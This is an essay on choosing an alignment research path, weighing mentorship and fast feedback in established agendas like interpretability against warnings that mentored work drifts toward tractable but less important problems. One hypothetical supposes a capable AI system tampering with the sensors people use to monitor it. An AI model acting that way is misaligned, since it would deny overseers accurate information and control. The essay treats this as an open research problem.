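# Mentors and feedback as reasons to join an established alignment agenda

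## How newcomers enter alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their builders and users intend, and how to tell when they don't. It is part of AI safety, which also covers governance, security and misuse. Much of the work is experiments on large language models. A smaller part is mathematics and philosophy aimed at systems more capable than today's.

Researchers disagree about which problems matter most and which methods could solve them, so the field has split into agendas, which are lines of research with a shared problem statement, methods and open questions. Newcomers have to pick one early. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a research fellowship in Berkeley and London, divides its places into streams. MATS's *Autumn 2026* defines a stream as having a research agenda and one or more mentors who lead it. MATS compares applying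 to streams to applying to PhD supervisors.

Some people advise newcomers to join an agenda that many researchers already work on, because those researchers can teach them. Others worry about lock-in, where people stay with their first framing or agenda because of habit, skills they have already built, reputation or deference, even when the evidence would favor a change.

### What makes an agenda established

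An established agenda has several experienced researchers, standard tools, published results and agreed ways to tell whether a project worked. These all come in degrees, and an agenda can have some without the others.

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to read a model's internal computations, has most of the advantages that draw newcomers to an established agenda. Training leaves a neural network with a vast array of numbers that no programmer wrote, and researchers try to work out which steps inside it produced a particular output. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says the purpose is to enable "more targeted interventions and safety measures". Fellows in its program built and released a method for drawing attribution graphs, which are partial maps of the steps a model took to reach an output. Other researchers can now use the method on supported models to form a hypothesis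 about what an internal feature does, change the feature's value, and see whether the output changes as expected. A beginner can run that check in an afternoon without waiting for a supervisor's opinion.

Interpretability also has experienced supervisors. Neel Nanda, who led a stream in MATS's *Summer 2026* program, had by then worked with about 60 MATS fellows. Researchers within the agenda take different approaches. Nanda uses whatever method suits the problem, including reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, while the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, looks for a systematic and theoretically grounded way to explain neural network behavior.

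Agent foundations is a theory-heavy agenda whose researchers try to say in mathematical terms what an agent is and how agents reason about themselves and each other. In Abram Demski's stream at MATS, fellows study, mainly by argument and proof, when one learning process with limited computing power should come to trust another, as a way to understand when people can justifiably trust an AI system. MATS warns applicants to its theory track that finding the right formalization is part of the job, that theory typically takes longer than experiments to produce results, and that many fellows will still be refining their work after the program ends. A mathematician can verify a proof, but it is harder to settle whether the theorem was worth proving. According to Demski's listing, a strong mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful. Agent foundations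 has experienced people and published results, but few standard tools or agreed tests of success.

MATS calls the two kinds of researcher that agendas need Iterators and Connectors. An Iterator advances an existing agenda, usually by experiment. A Connector creates a new agenda by connecting theoretical arguments with empirical techniques. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, explained the terms in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast from around January 2026. His example of a Connector is Buck Shlegeris, for his work on AI control, which looks for safeguards that work even if the AI system has bad intentions. The categories came from interviews with 31 research leads and hiring managers. According to Kidd, most people working in AI safety are Iterators.

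### Routes in

The most visible way into alignment research is a fellowship, a fixed-term program, usually of three to six months, that pairs newcomers with mentors on a research project. In spring 2026, Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that run such programs, estimated that more than 20 research fellowships had launched in recent years and that these would take 2,000 to 2,500 fellows during 2026. Some caution is warranted because the estimates appeared without a breakdown by program, in an announcement arguing that the field has done too much for researchers relative to managers and organizers. But the order of magnitude is probably right, since both organizations know these programs firsthand and had spoken with about 30 leaders of safety organizations.

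Newcomers usually take an introductory course from BlueDot Impact, learn the engineering at ARENA, do a first mentored project through SPAR, and then apply to MATS, hoping to get a junior research job afterwards. This order is largely optional. MATS has accepted people ranging from undergraduates to senior industry researchers into its empirical track. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the median fellow is 27, about a fifth have no bachelor's degree, and about 15% already have a doctorate.

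Others go straight to a safety team at an AI company or at a nonprofit such as Redwood Research. Kidd estimated that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year and that FAR.AI, a nonprofit, was doubling. But hiring managers tell him they struggle to find people who meet their standard. A job doesn't necessarily bring more supervision than a fellowship. Kidd mentioned managers at OpenAI with 10 to 20 people under them, and one at Anthropic with 18.

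Doctoral study is slower, but it gives a student years with one supervisor and a degree that employers outside alignment also recognize. Kidd thinks many people should stay in academia until they have the degree. How much alignment research students do depends on whether they find a supervisor who works on it or tolerates it.

Independent researchers live on grants from funders such as Coefficient Giving or the Long-Term Future Fund, and choose their own problems. Kidd encourages people to send funders a proposal for whatever fascinates them. A grant does not come with a mentor, so independent researchers have to find their own if they want one. People also move between these routes. MATS fellows, for example, are not employees. After the program, some continue as independent researchers on grants, while others take jobs at the companies whose staff mentored them.

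### What a fellow receives

For summer 2026, MATS (2026) offered twelve weeks in Berkeley or London, or in some cases remotely, with a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for compute, a private room, meals and travel. The autumn program lasts ten weeks and pays fellows $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for compute. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS has raised the stipend to $19,200 and the compute budget to $24,000.

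MATS says fellows should expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between, though this varies a good deal by mentor. Demski's default is an hour alone with each fellow and a two-hour group meeting. ARC's mentors give at least an hour, often two or three, and a typical fellow there spends about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. Arthur Conmy, who runs an interpretability stream, uses his weekly hour for a group meeting and fairly often adds unscheduled meetings.

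A MATS fellow who meets a mentor for an hour a week gets twelve hours of meetings over twelve weeks, during which the fellow works roughly 480 hours. Most feedback on whether the project is going well therefore has to come from the experiments, other fellows, or a research manager. Research managers are MATS staff who meet most fellows weekly and help with stalled projects and research plans. Fellows must submit a research plan partway through and present a poster at the end. About three quarters then continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months, during which MATS expects them to work much more independently.

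The Anthropic Fellows Program runs for four months and promises close mentorship from Anthropic researchers, along with a compute budget of about $15,000 a month. Fellows must work on empirical questions that fit Anthropic's research priorities, which include interpretability, control, security and model welfare. Applicants don't need a doctorate, publications or machine learning experience. The program took more than 200 people between early 2025 and its latest call for applications.

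At Anthropic, mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. Anthropic's stream within MATS works much the same way. In the summer 2026 version, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere pitched projects at an opening session. Fellows had about a week to try some out, and whoever had pitched the chosen project became its main mentor. Fellows could also pitch their own ideas.

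Other MATS streams vary in how much choice they give fellows. The mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assign the direction and leave fellows "significant tactical freedom". In a control stream, the mentor proposes several projects and also listens to suggestions. ARC weighs the fellow's preferences against its own research goals. Demski discusses his current research and the fellow's interests with the fellow, and they aim to settle on a topic by the second week. In nearly all of these streams, the mentor's agenda limits what the fellow can work on, so newcomers make their biggest choice of problem when they apply, before they have met the mentor.

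### Mentorship density

Mentorship density is the number of researchers able and willing to supervise an agenda, relative to the number of newcomers who want to work on it. MATS's own figures for its summer 2026 cohort, 120 fellows and 100 mentors, allow a rough calculation for a whole program. The number of applicants comes from a weaker source, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of the program's selection data. It counts 2,203 applications and 126 offers, an offer rate of 5.7%. The 120 places equal 5.4% of applications. These rates are plausible because Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS took 4 or 5% of those who filled in the first form for the previous cohort.

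There were 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. That ratio was down from 4.4 in MATS's *Summer 2022*, which had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, and 1.7 in MATS's *Summer 2025*, which had 98 fellows and 57 mentors.

But fellows per mentor is a poor measure of density, because a program can keep it low by turning people away. The definition includes everyone who wanted to do the work, and there were 22 applicants for each mentor. A year earlier there were about 26, based on the 1,454 applications reported in *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, from the same unsigned series. Over that year, applications rose by half and the number of mentors by three quarters, so density at MATS improved slightly.

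The number of mentors at MATS depends on selection as well as willingness. For summer 2025, 115 prospective mentors applied, twice as many as took part. According to Kidd, a committee of 20 to 40 senior researchers and organization leaders rates the applicants, and MATS then adjusts the list to keep some variety. An agenda may therefore have few mentors at MATS because it is short of supervisors or because the committee thinks less of it.

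Kidd also gave the division of mentors by subject for the cohort running at the time of the interview:

- evaluations (tests of what models can and will do), 27%
- interpretability, 26%
- oversight and control, 18%
- agency, 12%
- governance, 10%
- security, 9%

Interpretability thus had more than twice as many mentors as agency, the heading closest to agent foundations. Calculating density also requires the number of applicants. *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, another of the unsigned analyses, provides this for summer 2026 for streams open to empirical researchers. In the table, "ranked" means that at least one stream in the group listed the applicant as someone it would like to take.

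| Group of streams | Streams | Applicants | Applicants per stream | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 76 | 6.8% |
| Security | 2 | 142 | 71 | 2.8% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 64 | 8.6% |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 48 | 9.4% |

Interpretability has one of the largest supplies of mentors, but on these numbers it also had the most applicants per stream, with 76 compared to 48 for control and oversight.

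The comparison is rough because people could apply to several groups, one stream counts under both interpretability and control, and some streams have many mentors while others have one. The analysis also leaves out the places and applicants in Nanda's stream, which selects its fellows separately.

In the unsigned count of applicants, 687 people (31% of the total) ticked the theory track on the first form, and 36 of them received offers from some stream. Agency had 12% of mentors one cohort earlier. These figures hint at a shortage of supervisors for the people interested in theory, but ticking a box is weak evidence of interest, and the theory track also includes work on interpretability and AI welfare.

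People who recommend joining an established agenda give four reasons. The first is access to mentors. The second is a short feedback loop, in which a newcomer makes a research decision, soon learns how it turned out and adjusts. The third is clear success criteria, so that a newcomer and a supervisor can agree on whether a project worked. The fourth is legible career capital, meaning skills, papers, references and contacts that an employer or funder can assess without knowing the person.

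## The case for joining: mentors and fast feedback teach research skill

Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, wrote in *AGI safety career advice* (2023) that alignment is "mentorship-constrained", meaning that it is short of people who can teach research. He therefore thinks anyone with little research experience should make finding the best possible mentor their main priority. He suggests working in a professor's lab or taking an internship at an AI company. Some people do great work without a mentor, and Ngo doesn't discourage anyone who is excited to try, but he advises them to choose a type of research with fast feedback loops.

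Both pieces of advice help beginners catch mistakes they would otherwise miss. A mentor can point out a mistake, and an experiment that finishes in an hour can expose one. A beginner with neither may not discover a mistake for months.

Ngo is especially wary of junior researchers who want to do "conceptual research". He tells them to assume such work is useless until it leads to code or a proved theorem, and to expect to write the code or the proof themselves. He makes a partial exception for threat modeling, which means working out how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Senior researchers may eventually be able to think mainly at a high level, because they have intuitions from years of hands-on work. He thinks a junior researcher who plans to start with high-level thinking will predictably drift away from useful work.

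He still counts alignment theory among the three most promising categories of alignment research, along with mechanistic interpretability and scalable oversight (using powerful models to help people judge what AI systems do). But he warns that success in theory is even rarer than in the other two, and seems to require exceptional mathematical skill, a deep understanding of machine learning theory and good philosophical intuition.

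Ngo's claim about mentors supports joining an established alignment agenda only if the good mentors work on it. He thinks most of the best ones don't yet work on alignment, so a newcomer's best option may be outside the field. Since a doctorate takes years and AI may advance quickly, he adds that students should make sure their supervisor would be excited about some kind of alignment-relevant research.

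Ngo's description still looks right, even though the supply of mentors has grown since 2023. Most MATS applicants don't get a mentor, and interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 also pointed to a lack of senior researchers who can supervise juniors.

### Skills in order of feedback time

In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Neel Nanda explained in more detail how a beginner should use feedback. Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He treats research as a set of skills and sorts them by how long it takes people to find out whether they did well.

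| Wait for feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the agenda's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; deciding whether to continue or change direction; spotting a bad idea before working on it |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

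The boundaries are loose. Most bugs show up in minutes, but a subtle one, such as giving a model slightly misformatted text, can distort results for a long time before anyone notices.

Much of the table concerns research taste, the judgment that guides open-ended research decisions. People often use the term only for choosing a good problem, but Nanda uses it more broadly, and told 80,000 Hours that feedback on some parts of it comes sooner than on others. Tactical taste concerns experiments, and a researcher may learn within days or weeks whether an experiment was a good one. Strategic taste concerns problems and directions, and it can take weeks or months to learn whether a direction was worth following, and months to learn whether the whole project was.

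Nanda wants beginners to learn the skills with fast feedback first, mostly because they can practice those more often. Someone who runs five small experiments a day gets about 100 results in a working month, but may not learn in that time whether the project was worth starting.

He also says that taste becomes much easier to learn once the other skills are in place. This is probably because failure is hard to interpret without them. If a beginner's project finds nothing after four months, the idea may have been bad, the code may have had a bug, or the experiments may have tested the wrong thing. A researcher who can rule out the last two learns something about the idea.

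Nanda's recommended sequence for interpretability follows from this. A newcomer spends no more than a month on the basics, including coding a small language model from scratch. They then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, and review each project for at least an hour to work out what went wrong. After that they work in sprints of one or two weeks, and move to something else after each one unless the project looks truly promising.

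Deadlines are even tighter during the short projects. Someone who has learned nothing in two hours should try another approach, and after two or three failed approaches it's fine to pick another problem. In four weeks, a newcomer finishes between 4 and 20 projects. Few will be worth publishing, but each one takes the newcomer through the whole cycle of guessing, testing and reviewing.

Interpretability suits this approach because the experiments are quick, the teaching material is plentiful and much of the work needs little computing power. Nanda admits he is biased in the field's favor. Ngo, who works on other things, recommends Nanda's guide for learning empirical research. He says people from physics and mathematics often overestimate how much theory they need before starting. He thinks first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough and coding skill matters more.

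### Borrowing a problem

In Nanda's order, choosing good problems is the last skill beginners learn, but they need a problem to work on at once. He suggests they cheat by taking one from a mentor or extending a published paper.

Borrowing a project idea works because someone else has supplied the judgment the beginner lacks. A mentor who proposes a project has usually thought about whether it's feasible, and a paper with a clear result shows that at least one version of the experiment worked. The beginner can then practice running and interpreting experiments without risking several months on an untested idea. An established agenda makes borrowing easy because it has many papers to extend and many people with more ideas than time. In a new agenda, the founder may be the only person with a list of problems.

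Newcomers without a mentor can still build research skill. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that they should try small improvements to papers, or even random ideas, as long as they are willing to give them up. He thinks it is a mistake for them to hold out for the best possible project, because they don't yet have the judgment to recognize it.

He has also noticed that new researchers often become convinced of an idea well before they can tell a good idea from a bad one. He regularly mentors people who are too attached to a flawed idea to engage with criticism of it. Watching a few exciting ideas fail usually helps, and that takes much less time with five-day projects than with one-year grants.

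Working on a problem someone else chose is a temporary measure. Nanda expects people to learn to generate their own ideas eventually, but people who broadly agree with him differ over when newcomers should start choosing their own problems.

### A mentor as a source of training data

Nanda explains how people acquire taste by comparing a researcher to a neural network in training. A researcher's intuitions about what will work start out poor, like an untrained network's predictions, and improve with examples of what did work. Those examples arrive slowly, so taste takes a long time to develop.

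Nanda compares a mentor's judgments to labeled data and solo research to slow reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, each training example comes with a label, the correct answer. If a network outputs "dog" for a photograph labeled "cat", training adjusts the network. In reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward after a series of actions and has to determine which actions contributed to the reward. A solo researcher similarly makes hundreds of decisions during a project and may get one verdict at the end. A mentor can respond to a single decision on the day the researcher makes it, and can give reasons.

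Chris Olah, who hired Nanda onto Anthropic's interpretability team, reached a similar view earlier. In the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, he said taste is probably the hardest research skill to develop because the feedback is so slow. The most useful exercise he had found was to list problems that might be important and have someone else, ideally a mentor, rate each from one to ten. His *Research Taste Exercises* begins with the same idea. Olah concedes that these ratings are generally worse feedback than carrying out the idea, but he expects people to get orders of magnitude more of them. That seems plausible, since a large machine learning experiment can take a month to set up and run, while a mentor can react to ten ideas in an hour.

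Nanda built on Olah's exercises. He advises people to write down their questions before each meeting, along with a prediction of what the mentor will say and why. If the answer differs, they should find out what the mentor knew or noticed that they didn't. They should also repeat the mentor's reasoning in their own words and ask what they have missed. Nanda says paraphrasing is one of the most effective ways he has found to learn from people.

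Suppose a fellow has built a method that makes a model more truthful and wants to know why it works. Before asking the mentor whether to test it on a second model or look at its effect on individual layers, the fellow predicts that the mentor will say the second model. The mentor instead asks whether the method does better than simply telling the model to be truthful. The fellow asks where that question came from, then says, "So I should check that the method beats the obvious alternative before I study how it works?" The mentor agrees, but adds that the check can wait if the purpose is to understand the model and nobody intends to use the method. Because the fellow asked for the mentor's reasoning as well as instructions, they learned a rule and one of its exceptions in addition to what to do that week.

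Writing the prediction down matters because advice tends to sound obvious in hindsight. Without a record, the fellow could easily believe they would have thought of the comparison themselves.

The same exercise works with papers. A reader can stop after the introduction, predict the methods and results, and then read on. But papers are a biased sample, since researchers publish successes more often than failures. Nanda also warns that even good papers contain flaws and arbitrary decisions that beginners mistake for principled choices. A paper also can't explain why a particular guess was wrong.

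### How many labels a mentor provides

Suppose a solo researcher gets a verdict on a project every four months, or three a year. Another researcher meets a mentor weekly and predicts the mentor's answer on three decisions each time. Over 50 working weeks, the second researcher can check 150 predictions against the mentor's answers, which is 50 times the number of verdicts the solo researcher gets.

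A twelve-week fellowship would provide 36 pieces of feedback. The solo researcher would need 12 years to get feedback on 36 projects, and would have received none after the first twelve weeks.

The advantage is smaller than these numbers imply. Most questions in a weekly meeting concern the next experiment, so the labels mainly train tactical taste, while a project verdict provides some evidence about strategic taste. The solo researcher also gets plenty of quick feedback from experiments. But the mentor can also comment on strategic questions, for instance by rating ideas for future projects, and the solo researcher has no comparably fast way to answer those.

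The catch is that a mentor's label records the mentor's opinion, and the mentor can be wrong. More labels fix only part of this. A mentor's rating of an idea can be written as

rating = *q* + *b* + *e*

where *q* is how good the idea really is, *b* is a bias the mentor applies to all ideas of that kind, and *e* is random error. If the random errors are independent and have variance σ², then averaging *n* ratings reduces the variance from that source to σ²/*n*. With 150 ratings, very little of it remains. But *b* doesn't shrink at all. A diligent student who makes predictions every week will learn to reproduce the mentor's bias along with the mentor's knowledge.

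Experienced researchers disagree a lot. In one exercise, AI safety researchers compared pairs of research proposals that AI models had written. Their initial labels matched the preferences of other researchers, who had not done any labeling, only 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Agreement rose to 68% after the labelers discussed their disagreements in pairs and the organizers filtered the judgments, partly by keeping those made with strong confidence. Mentors probably disagree less about typical projects, because two proposals from a model may be close in quality and so harder to agree on. Still, this disagreement is a reason for a newcomer to ask more than one experienced person about an important decision, which is easier on an agenda with many of them.

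A newcomer could also ask an AI model, which would answer 150 questions in an afternoon. On 92 pairs of proposals, Claude Fable 5 picked the one researchers preferred 60% of the time, while an experienced safety researcher would do so an estimated 77% of the time. Models are improving quickly, but on this evidence a good human mentor is still the better source of feedback.

Project outcomes are also imperfect evidence of whether an idea was good. A good idea can fail because of a bug, and a bad one can get a striking result by luck. The solo researcher has only 3 outcomes to learn from, and so has reason to want more feedback, even if some of it is opinion. Whether a mentor's persistent bias is worse than the noise in project outcomes depends on the mentor.

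### What weekly supervision adds

Nanda takes on about eight MATS fellows roughly every six months. He puts them in pairs, gives each pair one project, and meets with each for an hour and a half a week. He spends six hours a week in these meetings, and each pair gets 18 hours with him over a twelve-week program.

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that 90 minutes is enough because fellows spend most of the rest of their time writing code, and they get feedback on that from the computer. He can't write the code for them and often doesn't read it. He contributes judgment about which experiments matter and which directions look promising, which takes him little time but would be hard for a fellow to replace. He also tries to select people who can already work fairly independently, so 90 minutes might not be enough for someone who can't.

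A mentor can point to an earlier paper that already tried the idea, or name the comparison that readers will expect. They can also spot a flaw that the fellows are too close to the work to notice, or point out a skill the fellows didn't know they lacked. Some people also work harder, or worry less over uncertain decisions, when they have to show someone their results every week.

Nanda considers pressure to abandon a failing project one of the most valuable things he provides. People working alone find this decision hard because they have put weeks into the project and can usually think of one more experiment that might save it, whereas a mentor has less invested. In a twelve-week program, dropping a failing project after three weeks instead of eight leaves a pair nine weeks for the next one instead of four.

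A mentor can apply this pressure too soon. Nanda says some conviction helps people get through the early part of a project, when nothing works yet, and a mentor who doesn't share it may kill an idea that would have succeeded. As a compromise, he suggests that researchers act with confidence from day to day but regularly step back to ask whether the evidence still supports the project. A weekly meeting is a natural time to do that.

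The benefits also depend on how well the mentor supervises, which is a different skill from research. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the most famous PhD supervisors are often the worst, because they're too busy or have no patience for teaching. He advises applicants to talk candidly with a supervisor's current students and ask how much of the supervisor's time they get and what they would change. If the students have bad things to say, he advises staying away, however good the supervisor's reputation.

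Nanda thinks newcomers should look for less prominent mentors. Someone who joined his team in the past six months is more likely to have time and still knows a lot that a beginner doesn't. For the same reason, he suggests emailing the first author of a paper, who usually did most of the work, instead of the well-known academic listed last. An agenda with many researchers is therefore more attractive than its number of senior researchers would suggest, because people who joined recently can also teach newcomers. Arthur Conmy, for example, was one of Nanda's MATS fellows and now runs an interpretability stream there.

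Mentors and fast feedback partly substitute for each other. If a newcomer can settle a question with an experiment that same day, they hardly need a mentor's opinion on it. Mentors save the most time when answers would otherwise take months. By this argument, people in slow theoretical agendas such as agent foundations need mentors more than people in interpretability do. Interpretability has many more mentors, so help is easier to get there, though each hour of it may be less useful.

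### What clear success criteria add

Clear success criteria let newcomers check much of their own work between meetings. For example, one of Nanda's beginner exercises is to make a small language model sound happier by changing its internal computations, and then test whether the change worked.

1. Have a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones.
2. Run each prompt through a small model, such as GPT-2 Small, and record its activations halfway through the network. Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes a piece of text.
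3. Average the activations for the happy prompts, average those for the sad prompts, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a list of numbers called a steering vector.
4. Add a multiple of the steering vector to the model's activations while it responds to some new prompts. Try several multiples, because the effect depends heavily on the strength.
5. Have another language model rate how happy the responses seem, with and without the steering vector.

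If the ratings go up, the exercise has worked. A newcomer who sees no change can check a few known causes. They may have chosen a poor multiple or mistakenly included the first token of each prompt (roughly, its first word), which often produces unusual activations.

The newcomer doesn't have to build much. Free software libraries such as TransformerLens and nnsight contain the code for reading and changing a model's activations, and ARENA's tutorials explain how to use it. On an agenda without shared tools, someone might spend weeks writing that code, and then have to work out whether a strange result came from the model or from a bug in their code.

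To tell whether steering is a good method, the newcomer needs to compare the higher ratings with a baseline, which is the result of a plausible alternative. The obvious alternative here is to ask the model to be happy. If that works just as well, someone who only wants happier responses has no reason to use a steering vector.

A second comparison is to add a random vector of the same size. If the ratings rise by the same amount, the original vector's supposed meaning did not cause the increase. Nanda gives RMU, a method for making a model lose dangerous knowledge, as an example of experienced researchers getting this wrong. Its creators thought it depended on a meaningful steering vector. Later researchers found that it worked by adding a very large vector that broke the model, and that a random one performed just as well.

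An established agenda also has known checks that its researchers expect before they believe a claim. For the steering exercise, they would want to see randomly chosen responses as well as the best ones, in case the model had begun to produce cheerful but incoherent text. They would also want to know that the newcomer had put as much effort into the baseline prompt as into tuning the vector. A beginner could learn these checks from a mentor or from careful reading, and then apply them to later projects.

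Research standards change, and people who learn only from papers may not notice. Interpretability researchers once considered finding a circuit, a small part of a model responsible for a particular task, to be a good result. Nanda says this is no longer enough and that researchers should use the circuit to learn something less obvious about the model. A newcomer working from older papers could complete a careful project to a standard that researchers have since abandoned, and a mentor could warn them in the first week.

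A newcomer to agent foundations has no score to improve or standard baseline to beat, and would struggle to judge alone whether a definition is the right one. Someone doing the steering exercise can tell clearly the same day whether it worked, although making GPT-2 sound cheerful may have very little to do with alignment.

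## The case against: a mentor's agenda can teach the wrong problem

People who warn newcomers away from established agendas doubt that the mentors on those agendas know which problems matter, though they mostly accept that mentors and quick experiments teach research skill.

Critics argue first that alignment has no paradigm. In a field with a paradigm, researchers agree on the central questions and roughly what an answer would look like, so a student joining a chemistry laboratory can assume the chemist has good reasons for the project. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (November 2025), tsvibt calls alignment "pre-paradigm", meaning that nobody is close to knowing how to look for a solution. He has worked for about ten years on how to design artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's) that does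 what people want.

If he is right, someone can spend ten years on an agenda and become an expert in its methods without learning whether it will work. An experienced interpretability researcher can tell a newcomer that an experiment lacks a baseline, but neither of them has seen whether interpretability helps control an AI system far more capable than people, because nobody has yet had to control one.

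This argument has limits, because researchers can learn that an approach fails without knowing what would succeed, and someone with ten years' experience has usually watched several approaches fail. An experienced researcher's doubts about an idea therefore deserve more weight than their enthusiasm for one. tsvibt himself tells newcomers to study what earlier researchers learned.

### The hardest problems may attract the fewest mentors

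tsvibt thinks the most important problems in alignment tend to be "illegible". He has in mind questions like what values are, what a concept is and how goodness works, which are hard to explain to an outsider and hard to turn into a project with a visible result. He expects people who work on them to have more trouble getting grants, research positions, collaborators and mentors.

If so, a newcomer who picks an agenda for its mentors will usually end up working on something less important. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 10 of alignment's 100 open problems are essential, and that 1 of those 10 has a mentor, as do 45 of the other 90. A newcomer who picks at random among the 46 problems with mentors has about a 2% chance of working on an essential one, compared with 10% for someone who picks at random from all 100. To make up the difference, a mentor would have to make success on an essential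 problem 4.6 times as likely.

That is a lot to expect from an hour a week, but it may be reasonable if beginners who tackle such problems alone almost never succeed, as Ngo's warning about conceptual research roughly implies.

The argument also works only if the most important problems are the hardest to explain. tsvibt thinks they are because minds are large, complicated and full of features people don't yet know how to think about, so researchers who discuss only what they can measure or prove will miss most of what matters. That could be true, but confused questions are also hard to explain, and a funder who can't follow a proposal can't easily tell whether it is deep or muddled.

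tsvibt also doesn't offer newcomers a better agenda to join. When a reader asked what proper alignment research would be, he compared the field to people in ancient Greece trying to reach the moon. He said most current alignment research is like making nicer sketches of the moon with the naked eye. Some interpretability is like learning to grind stone, which might eventually lead to telescopes. Most agent foundations is like mathematicians playing around, which would lead to calculus, but only after a very long time. As far as he knows, nobody has found an approach that would get there sooner.

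His advice is therefore mostly about how to think. He tells newcomers to invent a proposal for safe AGI, work out the fundamental reason it can't succeed, and then do the same with other proposals, including some from the literature. He prefers complete proposals to partial ones, because someone who designs only one part can leave the main difficulty to another part that nobody is examining. He recommends doing this exercise five or ten times as much as a newcomer otherwise would.

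tsvibt is frank about the price. He expects people who take his advice to make sacrifices, suggests that they do some more legible work alongside it, and tells them to keep a way out. He thinks it is much healthier to decide the price is too high than to take a loosely related job and pretend that it addresses the hard problems. He also says that he is giving advice without evidence and that he doesn't know whether his own mentoring has succeeded. So a newcomer has little way to check whether his method works, and would be taking it largely on trust from an experienced person, which is what he warns against.

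He doesn't object to mentors, but he wants them to give firm but abstract advice, like a climbing coach who tells someone to try a wider range of moves instead of telling them where to put a foot. He also thinks mentors generally shouldn't tell newcomers to defer to a particular person on a key question. Someone with this view would worry about Nanda's exercise of predicting a mentor's answers. It might improve a newcomer's choice of experiments while also teaching them to share the mentor's assumptions about what the experiments are for.

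### Researchers may drift toward problems they can solve

John Wentworth, who has trained MATS fellows, gives another explanation for why mentors might gather around the wrong problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he says he thinks most people in AI safety work on what is easy. He compares them to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

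Wentworth's main example follows two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on a project. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She learns why the problem is hard, realizes she has made no progress and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. He gets some small results, so he carries on, and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any problem likely to decide whether people can align advanced AI. But funders can easily see Bob's results and can't easily measure how much they help.

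Wentworth also thinks people flinch from hard problems before they have tried them. Another of his invented researchers, Carol, notices that a capable AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, sees nowhere to begin, and turns to something easier. She then finds a reason to justify the switch, perhaps that future AI systems will solve the harder version. Wentworth expects that if someone refuted this reason, she would soon find another.

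This claim about flinching is hard to test because Wentworth treats the reasons people give for easier work as rationalizations. He apologizes to the researchers he describes and admits he is being unfair to them. A commenter on his essay offers some anecdotal support, recalling that about five years earlier researchers said openly that the real problems were too difficult and that they had to eat and have friends.

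The story of Alice and Bob is more convincing, since neither has to fool themselves. Wentworth's story ends with Bob getting funded, but Bob might later become a mentor, and then the effect would compound. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on tractable ones, and that 10% of the first group and 60% of the second stay in the field. That leaves 5 people who can mentor on hard problems and 30 who can mentor on tractable ones. If the next 100 newcomers split in proportion to the available mentors and stay at the same rates, about 97% of those who stay will work on tractable problems, even though the field began with an even split and nobody decided to abandon the hard ones.

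Several of the commenters described similar pressures. One thought almost all junior researchers have reason to keep producing papers for longer than they should. This commenter would have stopped sooner without short grants that required visible progress. Another complained that BlueDot's introductory course had dropped its module on agent foundations and steered people toward experimental work at AI companies. These are individual impressions from around the start of 2025, but they suggest the pressure can begin before a newcomer has a mentor.

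In the same discussion, a doctoral student in physics asked how to find out whether they had anything to contribute to alignment. They were willing to be an underpaid assistant to someone with big theoretical ambitions, but worried that applying to MATS would lead to streetlight research. Some people recommended MATS anyway, because the student would meet researchers with many views and could drop a poor project afterwards. tsvibt disagreed. He thought the program would use up motivation the student could have put into original thinking, and would surround them with people who expected them to work on tractable problems and apply for the next grant. He suggested that with $30,000 a year the student could start thinking about AGI alignment from scratch.

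A commenter who was involved in MATS replied that good mentors and critical peers are extremely valuable to new researchers. But they agreed that fellows shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so soon, and wanted some fellows to have one or two years to explore without a six-month deadline. That would address tsvibt's complaint about grants but do little about the influence of the people around a fellow.

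### What Wentworth's argument leaves open

Wentworth acknowledges that this kind of selection can't show that tractable problems are the wrong ones. He assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong things, and refers doubters to other essays for the reasons. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept the whole story about Alice and Bob and conclude only that an agenda's popularity is poor evidence of its importance.

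People who work on the hard problems also disagree about which ones they are. One commenter noted that the lists of core problems Wentworth relies on all differ. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, even wrote a list of 27 disagreements with a list by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. The commenter guessed that alignment researchers have persisted with doomed or irrelevant approaches about as often as they have retreated to easy ones. This is also a problem for tsvibt's argument, because a newcomer who leaves an established agenda to work on something harder may choose the wrong hard problem, and may take longer to notice without results or a mentor.

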